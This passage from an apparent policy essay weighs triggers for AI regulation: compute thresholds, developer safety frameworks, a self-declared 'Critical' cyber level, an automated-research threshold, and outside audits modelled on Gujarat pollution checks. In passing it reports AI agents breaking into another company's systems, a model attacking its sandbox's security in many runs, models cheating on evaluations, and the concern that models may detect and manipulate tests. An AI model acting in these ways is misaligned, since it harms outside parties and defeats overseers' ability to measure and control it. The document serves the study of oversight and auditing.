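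Epoch doesn't conclude that regulators should stop using compute as a trigger. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute, and a filter only has to find models worth examining. The DeepSeek example is a problem for this defence, but so far it shows only that some capable models fall below the compute threshold, not that they are as dangerous as the models above it.

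### Capability scores, users and companies

The alternatives measure something closer to the risk or are harder to distort through changes in training, but none does everything that compute does. The first three rows of the table follow Heim and Koessler's assessment:

| Indicator | Link to risk | Known before training? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Crude | Yes | Yes, with help from cloud companies |
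| Capability tests | Closer, but still imperfect | No, only rough forecasts | With difficulty |
| Effective compute (adjusted for better training methods) | As good as the performance measure behind it | No | With difficulty |
| Number of users | Shows how far a harm could spread | No | After release, from the company's records |
| Company revenue or spending | Indirect | Yes | Yes, from its accounts |

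Capability tests come closest to what regulators want to know. But small changes in the wording of a question can change the result a great deal, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler also think companies could game tests more easily than compute, since a model can score badly on a test and still have the skill it is meant to measure. (Developers already set capability thresholds of their own, which raise further problems.)

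Cohere suggests examining the models that score in the top few per cent on regularly updated tests. This threshold would adjust without officials having to revise it. But it would always select roughly the same share of models, however safe or dangerous they are as a group. A developer would also not know whether the rule applied to its model until it had finished training and seen its competitors' scores.

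The number of users is a suitable trigger for harms that grow with reach, such as errors that millions of people rely on. The EU already applies extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and its AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. But a single malicious user can misuse a dangerous model, and thieves could steal a model before it has any users. Heim and Koessler therefore see user numbers as a useful addition to compute.

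Regulators could also select the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) argues for this and suggests a company's spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Epoch also mentions organisation-level regulation as an option. A spending trigger avoids arguments about which operations belong to which model, because money spent on a teacher, a reward model or a failed experiment all counts towards the same total. Regulating the company can also cover models it uses internally and has not released.

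Spending is a better test than revenue for this purpose because it would include a new company that trains huge models before it has many customers. But someone has to define which spending counts as AI research, and a company that spends heavily on self-driving cars may pose none of the risks the rule is meant to address. A spending threshold would also miss an efficient developer with a small budget. A compute threshold would tend to miss the same companies, because compute is a large part of AI companies' spending.

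How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as which ones it uses. California applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold. This keeps small firms out, but it also exempts developers that should be covered if they fall below either threshold. A rule that covered any company above either a compute threshold or an AI spending threshold would catch more of the right companies, but also more of the wrong ones. If the rule at first required only a notification and a basic set of tests, it would place little burden on companies covered by mistake.

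## Triggers that AI developers define, measure and report themselves

Under a compute law, a government sets the threshold and the developer measures its own compute. The leading developers also have policies, called safety frameworks, under which they set the thresholds as well as measure their models against them. The frameworks published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each list capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as skill at hacking, at which the company intends to add tests or safeguards.

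These frameworks began as voluntary policies. They later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Google DeepMind controls nearly every step of its Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 versions, the company defined "critical capability levels", including one for help with cyberattacks, and chose and ran most of the tests itself. It set a lower alert threshold so that tests would give warning before a model reached a critical level, and its own governance bodies reviewed the response. It can also rewrite the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic offer more evidence of how such rules work once a threshold is reached, because each announced in autumn 2026 that it had reached one of its own.

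### OpenAI declares a model "Critical"

"Critical" is the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

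OpenAI wrote this definition, chose the tests and decided what the results meant. Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes attacks on known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen test material during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in browser software made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

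On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the evidence in OpenAI's published summary covers a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could apparently have argued that two systems were not "many" and that the label did not apply. It may have tested more than it described, but it appears to have resolved the doubt against its own commercial interest.

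Partly because of the label, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the new monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason, an incident in which the company's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident and held back a large training run until 28 August.

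OpenAI then also judged its own safeguards, and concluded that they reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol without its usual safeguards tried in 56% of runs to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework leaves OpenAI to decide whether a refusal rate of 91.5% is high enough.

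### Anthropic's line for automated research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself. It worries that every other dangerous ability could then develop very quickly. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research.

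Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together equal a ninefold increase in scale. Two normal years multiply the scale by 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that manages 81-fold in one year has doubled its pace. In general, if a normal year multiplies the scale by g, a year at m times the normal pace multiplies it by

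g^m.

The doubling counts only if it meets several conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects it.
2. It holds against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

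The first two conditions involve a number, but it depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models, which nobody can directly observe. The last two require judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on the company's risk assessments. They also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

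The policy requires a full outside review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and has left important information out of the public version of its risk report. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, the rule would therefore not require a review that could catch the mistake. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review at any time, which partly addresses this problem, and Anthropic has also invited reviewers when the rule didn't require it.

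#### Revising the rule on the way to the line

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and rewrote it in February 2026. In April 2026 it clarified that the pace of progress had to double, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only restored progress to its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that, even though AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

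The reason is sensible, and Anthropic publishes a log of every change. But under most legal triggers, the evaluated party can't settle such a question by itself. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering another update in November, to preserve human control over the development of its models.

An earlier revision extended the time limit for testing from three months to six after Anthropic missed a deadline. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, an omission that can make a model look less capable than it is. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. Longer intervals may well have produced better tests, as Anthropic argued, but it was able to change its own deadline, which a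 Spanish firm that files its accounts late can't do.

### A factor of 1.97

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's threshold was about very small differences. In May, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about AI research (METR, 2026). The report's evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

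In its August report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. At that pace, a company makes 1.97 years of progress in a year, about 11 days of progress short of the threshold. In the policy's example, scale would grow 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but readers of the public report could not tell how close the figure was to 2.

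In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development depend heavily on what the analyst measures. Kwa (2026), at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming code quality stayed the same, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports on a broader METR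 investigation, which included staff polls and scores for unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares METR's estimate with an earlier one that did not include the newest internal models.

| What the figure measures | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Staff's own view of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls and interviews |
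| Output per researcher, from coding agents alone | More than 2 times | Kwa's model |
| Growth in benchmark scores, before adding the newest internal models | About 1.7 times | An Anthropic system card, as reported by thezvi |
| Growth in benchmark scores, with internal models | 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Only the last two rows measure what the policy is about. A researcher can be 12 times as productive without the company making progress 12 times as fast. If, to pick an illustrative figure, half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments, then using AI to make the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.85 times as fast. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

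METR's figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. The choice of baseline could also determine whether the figure reaches 2. METR compares growth since October 2025 with growth before it, but Anthropic's policy requires a baseline without significant AI help. If AI had already supplied a tenth of the earlier pace (an invented figure), the correct baseline would be 10% lower and the factor would rise from 1.9 to 2.1. Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI. If Anthropic is right, the faster pace of 2025 belongs in the baseline, which makes a doubling harder to reach.

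#### Crossing by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in a filing to American regulators before its stock-market listing. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold but that this judgment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model while the filing concerns where Anthropic's research is heading.

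A good argument for counting expectations is that benchmark scores measure models after the research behind them is complete, so a company that waits for the scores to show a doubling will respond late. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

However, outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it is based on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Zinner, the redactions covered forecasts for future models, and the filing did not state which models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. The redacted forecasts supported a stricter conclusion in this case, but equally secret forecasts could have supported a more lenient one.

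### How scoring choices move a result

Judgement affects the result even when an outside organisation does the scoring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tests, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored.

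A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, completes 40 honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 35:

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40 of 100, or 40% | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 40 of 75, or 53% | Yes |
| As success | 65 of 100, or 65% | Yes |

None of these ways of scoring cheating is obviously right. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task, or it may have found an easier way to score well. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do a week of honest engineering, cheating should not count as success. But if the concern is that a model could get around its restrictions, the test should also detect the ability to cheat.

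METR published all three estimates for Sol and did not regard the result as robust. If a safety framework had set a cutoff at 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would have decided whether Sol crossed it. A developer that runs its own tests can choose that rule after seeing how each option would affect its product. A framework could prevent this by setting the scoring rule before testing begins.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index raises a different problem, because the company says it used its own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Anthropic estimated the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Nathan Calvin includes the 26% figure in a list of criticisms, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

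A constant bias in Claude's favour can't explain the rise, because it would have inflated the February figure too. But if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if the August work was harder to judge, part of the rise could come from the ratings. Nothing published shows that it did. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the rated work from both months.

### When the company can change the consequence

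A company can weaken a rule without moving the threshold, by changing what happens when a model crosses it. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still barred the company from deploying a model past a threshold without the required safeguards.

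Version 3.0, which Anthropic released in February 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments. The current text obliges Anthropic to delay a model past the research threshold in two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
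| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |

Neither row applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but it does not promise one.

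The company justifies the change by arguing that risk depends on the whole industry. If one developer stops while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers determine how fast the industry moves, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. This argument has force, but it is strongest when competition is close, which is also when a promise to stop would hurt the company most. The agency in Frankel and Kartik's model similarly had to keep to its rule even when the latest data gave it reason to change. Calvin objects that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

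Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down without a formal obligation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures at the end of November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the essay. Anthropic presumably chose a shorter one because it is acting alone, and a long wait would make it lose ground to companies that don't wait.

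### The six powers compared

The table applies the six powers over an indicator to five evaluated or evaluating parties. No study has compared them directly, so the entries are an inference from their separate cases:

| Power | Colombian household | Colombian mayor | Spanish firm | Developer under a compute law | Developer under its own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the indicator | No | No | No | No | Yes |
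| Set the cutoff | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Produce the quantity | Yes, by what it owns and earns | No | Yes, by what it sells | Yes, by how it trains the model | Yes, by how it trains the model |
| Measure it | No | Yes, through municipal interviewers | Yes, in its accounts | Yes, by its own estimate | Yes, with tests it selects |
| Report it | Partly, by its answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it can redact the evidence |
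| Revise the rule | No | No | No | No, though in the EU it can contest its classification | Yes |

The mayor and the Spanish firm could falsify figures but could not change the rule. Only the last column has a "yes" in every row. A developer with all six powers has little need to falsify figures, because it can define a threshold that is hard to reach or decide that a borderline result falls short.

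When a developer holds all these powers, outsiders have less to compare its claims with, though holding them doesn't prove that it abuses them. Spanish auditors could check a firm's sales against its customers' purchase records, and Colombian researchers could compare the official scores with independent surveys. Anthropic's rate of progress has no similar independent record, because the models that matter most are unreleased and the company holds their test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information.

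### Why ordinary checks for gaming work less well

Unlike a house or a set of accounts, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A test could therefore give a false result even when the developer is honest.

There are also too few developers for a density test, which looks for an unusually large number of results just below a cutoff. If one developer is expected there, finding two or even three could easily be chance. Anthropic's 1.97 would be suspicious if it were one of many similar figures, but alone it is not evidence of motive.

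An outsider can instead follow one company over time, as researchers did with European banks, and check how close it was to a threshold when it revised the definition. Anthropic's July revision took effect on 8 July, and METR's finding concerns the models that existed on 15 July. The company was still settling what the threshold meant at about the time it may have crossed it. The timing could be innocent, since people notice what is unclear in a definition when they have to apply it, but it is still a reason to have someone else approve such changes.

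#### Reasons not to understate a model's abilities

Unlike tax evaders, who gain nothing from telling anyone about their hidden income, AI developers sell ability, and high scores attract customers. OpenAI published Astra's perfect ExploitBench score in the same announcement that called the model Critical, and planned to offer the model's advanced cyber abilities to people who defend computer systems. A company can't easily advertise its model as the best at finding security flaws while telling the public that it is poor at hacking. This should discourage developers from understating their models' abilities, although nobody has measured by how much.

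The push is weaker for abilities that customers don't buy. Anthropic's research threshold concerns work inside the company, and the models behind the recent acceleration were not on sale. Investors may have provided the push instead. A company about to list its shares has legal reasons to disclose a known risk, and some investors may welcome news that research is speeding up. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either consideration affected the November filing.

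A developer's incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on the consequences of crossing it. OpenAI released Astra after adding safeguards. By the time Anthropic declared its threshold met, its policy no longer required it to pause in every such case. Both declarations are evidence that developers will sometimes report against their immediate interest. But neither company had to stop selling its main product as a result, so the two cases are weak evidence of what a developer would report if it had to stop.

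A severe consequence for reaching a threshold offers more protection if the developer reports honestly, but it also gives the developer more reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold. A milder consequence weakens that incentive but offers less protection. A tax authority can avoid this trade-off by sending its own auditor, but a framework that lets the developer decide whether its model has reached the threshold can't.

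### The developers' case

Developers have a serious argument for doing most of this work themselves. They know how to get the best performance from their models, they see problems first, and they can test a model before anyone outside knows it exists. Tests also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. A government that had fixed Astra's tests a year earlier might have relied on a benchmark on which the model could get a perfect score.

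Some secrecy is also justified. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that METR was worried about. Brundage and colleagues, who favour much stronger outside auditing, agree that many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

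Outside reviewers have so far agreed with much of what the developers concluded. METR shared Anthropic's view that the risk from its July models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section of the August report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication checks.

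Developers' expertise and access are good reasons to let them build and run tests, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much danger is acceptable, rule on their own borderline cases or change a threshold as they approach it. Those decisions depend on how much risk the public will accept as well as on technical knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI policy in general, in which governments draw on industry's expertise but have independent parties verify its safety claims and risk assessments. Anthropic goes further in its policy and suggests that third parties should ultimately determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

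## Checking an indicator the evaluated party controls

An AI developer can invite outsiders to check its tests, but outsiders who depend on the developer for money or access have a reason to please it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test what happened when the factories lost that choice (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

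### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court ordered the audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state over waste dumped in an irrigation canal. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, took air and water readings and sent a report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an audit firm couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report.

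Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities for two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

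1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

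Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, and the regulator never saw the results.

### False readings and real pollution

Plants may emit at most 150 milligrams of airborne particles per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings that fell just below this limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
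|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. A density test on the auditors' figures would have detected the bunching but not its cause. The colleges' readings didn't bunch, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply or if the regulator had set a limit that most plants already met.

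Across all pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. With assigned auditors, the gap was about 5 points, a reduction of 81%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants they had been assigned to. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

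About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that several of the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by a third to almost a half, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

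The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cut pollution in response to accurate readings where they had reason to fear a penalty.

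### What the package can't separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some wouldn't work alone. An auditor with a higher fee but no rechecks could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would get more work.

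The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under that system jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate, but Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative.

The new system also did nothing about plants that sent in no report, since even an honest auditor can't correct for a missing one. Under either system, about 30% of plants didn't file in a given year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to.

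Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for the whole state in 2015. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from 3ie, which helped fund the study, notes that the state still hadn't introduced on-site rechecks four years later. Officials read the audit reports instead. No group in the experiment had assigned auditors without rechecks, so the original results don't establish how well the system Gujarat adopted works. Two other states considered the reform but left plants to certify themselves.

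Gujarat has since tried continuous measurement. J-PAL describes an experiment among factories in the city of Surat with devices that send live emissions readings. Factories that had to trade pollution permits emitted 20% to 30% less than those under the ordinary rules. Both groups were part of the monitoring scheme, so better measurement alone can't explain the difference.

### Who checks AI developers

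The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model and its source code, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

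Like the Gujarat experiment, these powers prevent the evaluated party from choosing who checks it. But the Commission uses them case by case, whereas every reading by an assigned auditor in Gujarat had a known chance of being rechecked. For its routine duties, a developer still relies mainly on its own work. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluations, but only if the developer can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

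In September 2026, Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators". *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these outside teams would have desks, badges, company laptops and almost the same permissions as the company's own risk staff, and would be free to publish what they found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. The same month, six technology companies signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it includes internal controls and an external auditor but has no legal force.

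| Check | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Plant visits, some repeated by colleges | The regulator can fine or close the plant |
| EU evaluation | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Documents, model and source code | Orders, withdrawal or fines |
| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | Close to that of internal risk staff | The evaluators can publish it |
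| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Unclear | No legal penalty |

US states are also considering outside checks. Illinois plans audits from 2028, and California's legislators have considered bills on certifying AI developers (SB 813) and registering AI auditors (AB 1405). A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does little about the problem Gujarat had if a developer can still choose the most lenient auditor on the list.

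Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and decisions as they happen, which a visiting auditor might miss. But working beside the staff every day could make them less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues also think longer assignments may make sense when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business, as is surely true of an AI developer.

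The freedom to publish will matter only if it covers the evidence behind a conclusion, much of which Anthropic redacted from METR's October review.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for AI than for pollution. In the Gujarat study, dozens of firms could all take the same readings, whereas AI evaluators specialise in areas such as biological risk or deception. Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder still, because nobody has a correct result to compare theirs with. Two evaluators could both wrongly conclude that a model can't do something because neither found the right way to ask.

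A central pool of money and regular rechecks would be easier to copy. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund audits without relying on the developer, including payments from insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but they don't yet recommend one. They also want a body like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

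### How deep an audit goes

A report that an outsider has "audited" an AI company could mean three weeks of sending questions to a model or years of access to everything the company does. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, querying several versions of a model | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between company documents and practice |
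| 2 | Months, with internal documents, some training logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring systems or chips |
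| 4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

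An auditor at the first level takes most of what the company says at face value. Like the Gujarat regulators who read audit reports at their desks, this auditor can catch a report that contradicts itself but not one that is consistently false. At the second level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At the third level, someone other than the company has to fund the audit.

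An accurate audit of one model can also be misleading about the company, because developers keep many versions, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Even a released model can become riskier when the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire when the conditions they depend on change.

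### Measuring compute from outside

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on training compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical way to verify them. Training compute should still be easier to check than a model's abilities, because it is a number that depends on physical chips.

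Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical source today. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier hardware example, and a cloud company would notice a customer that large. But if the customer split the work evenly between two providers, each would see only 35 million chip-hours, so someone would have to combine their records. Developers with their own data centres don't appear in any cloud company's bills.

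Software can also recognise AI training from its use of power, network and memory. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for such software, but only with customers who weren't trying to hide anything. Even that accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95% of each type. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so 84% of its flags are wrong. A regulator could avoid most of these false alarms by looking only at very large jobs.

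The most direct method would be a meter on the chip that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that could do this, but they were designed to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He thinks their designers should follow nuclear inspectors and try to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible.

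Even a perfect meter couldn't show whether a model is above the EU's threshold, because whether the Commission counts an operation depends on the operation's purpose, which a meter can't detect. An auditor would still need the developer's records to work out which operations count, but the meter would limit how much the developer could leave out.

### Cost, secrecy, security and scarce expertise

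An audit costs the largest developers relatively little. Even a $600,000 audit would add less than 1% to the estimated $70 million cost of a training run at 10^26 operations. A small company might give up on a product rather than pay for an audit, which is a reason to limit audits to companies above a threshold, but not to exempt the biggest ones. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive, and nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

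Secrecy and security are harder problems. An auditor who can examine a model's internals could leak valuable methods, and a thief could target the auditor instead of the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, use monitored laptops or divide the work so nobody sees everything. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a secure computing environment that protects both the model and the tests, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so auditors should get deep access only when they need it to answer the question.

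The shortage of experts may be the most serious limit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Strict independence rules would exclude some of the people who understand the models best, but loose rules would recreate the conflict of interest in Gujarat. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other experts do specific tasks if they disclose their interests.

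A regulator with few experts could also have them recheck a random sample of each developer's tests. This takes less work than repeating all of them, and the developer can't know in advance which results will be checked. In Gujarat, the package of measures that worked included rechecking one reading in five.

### Judging a trigger: the case of SB 53

The same five steps can be used to judge any trigger for scrutiny:

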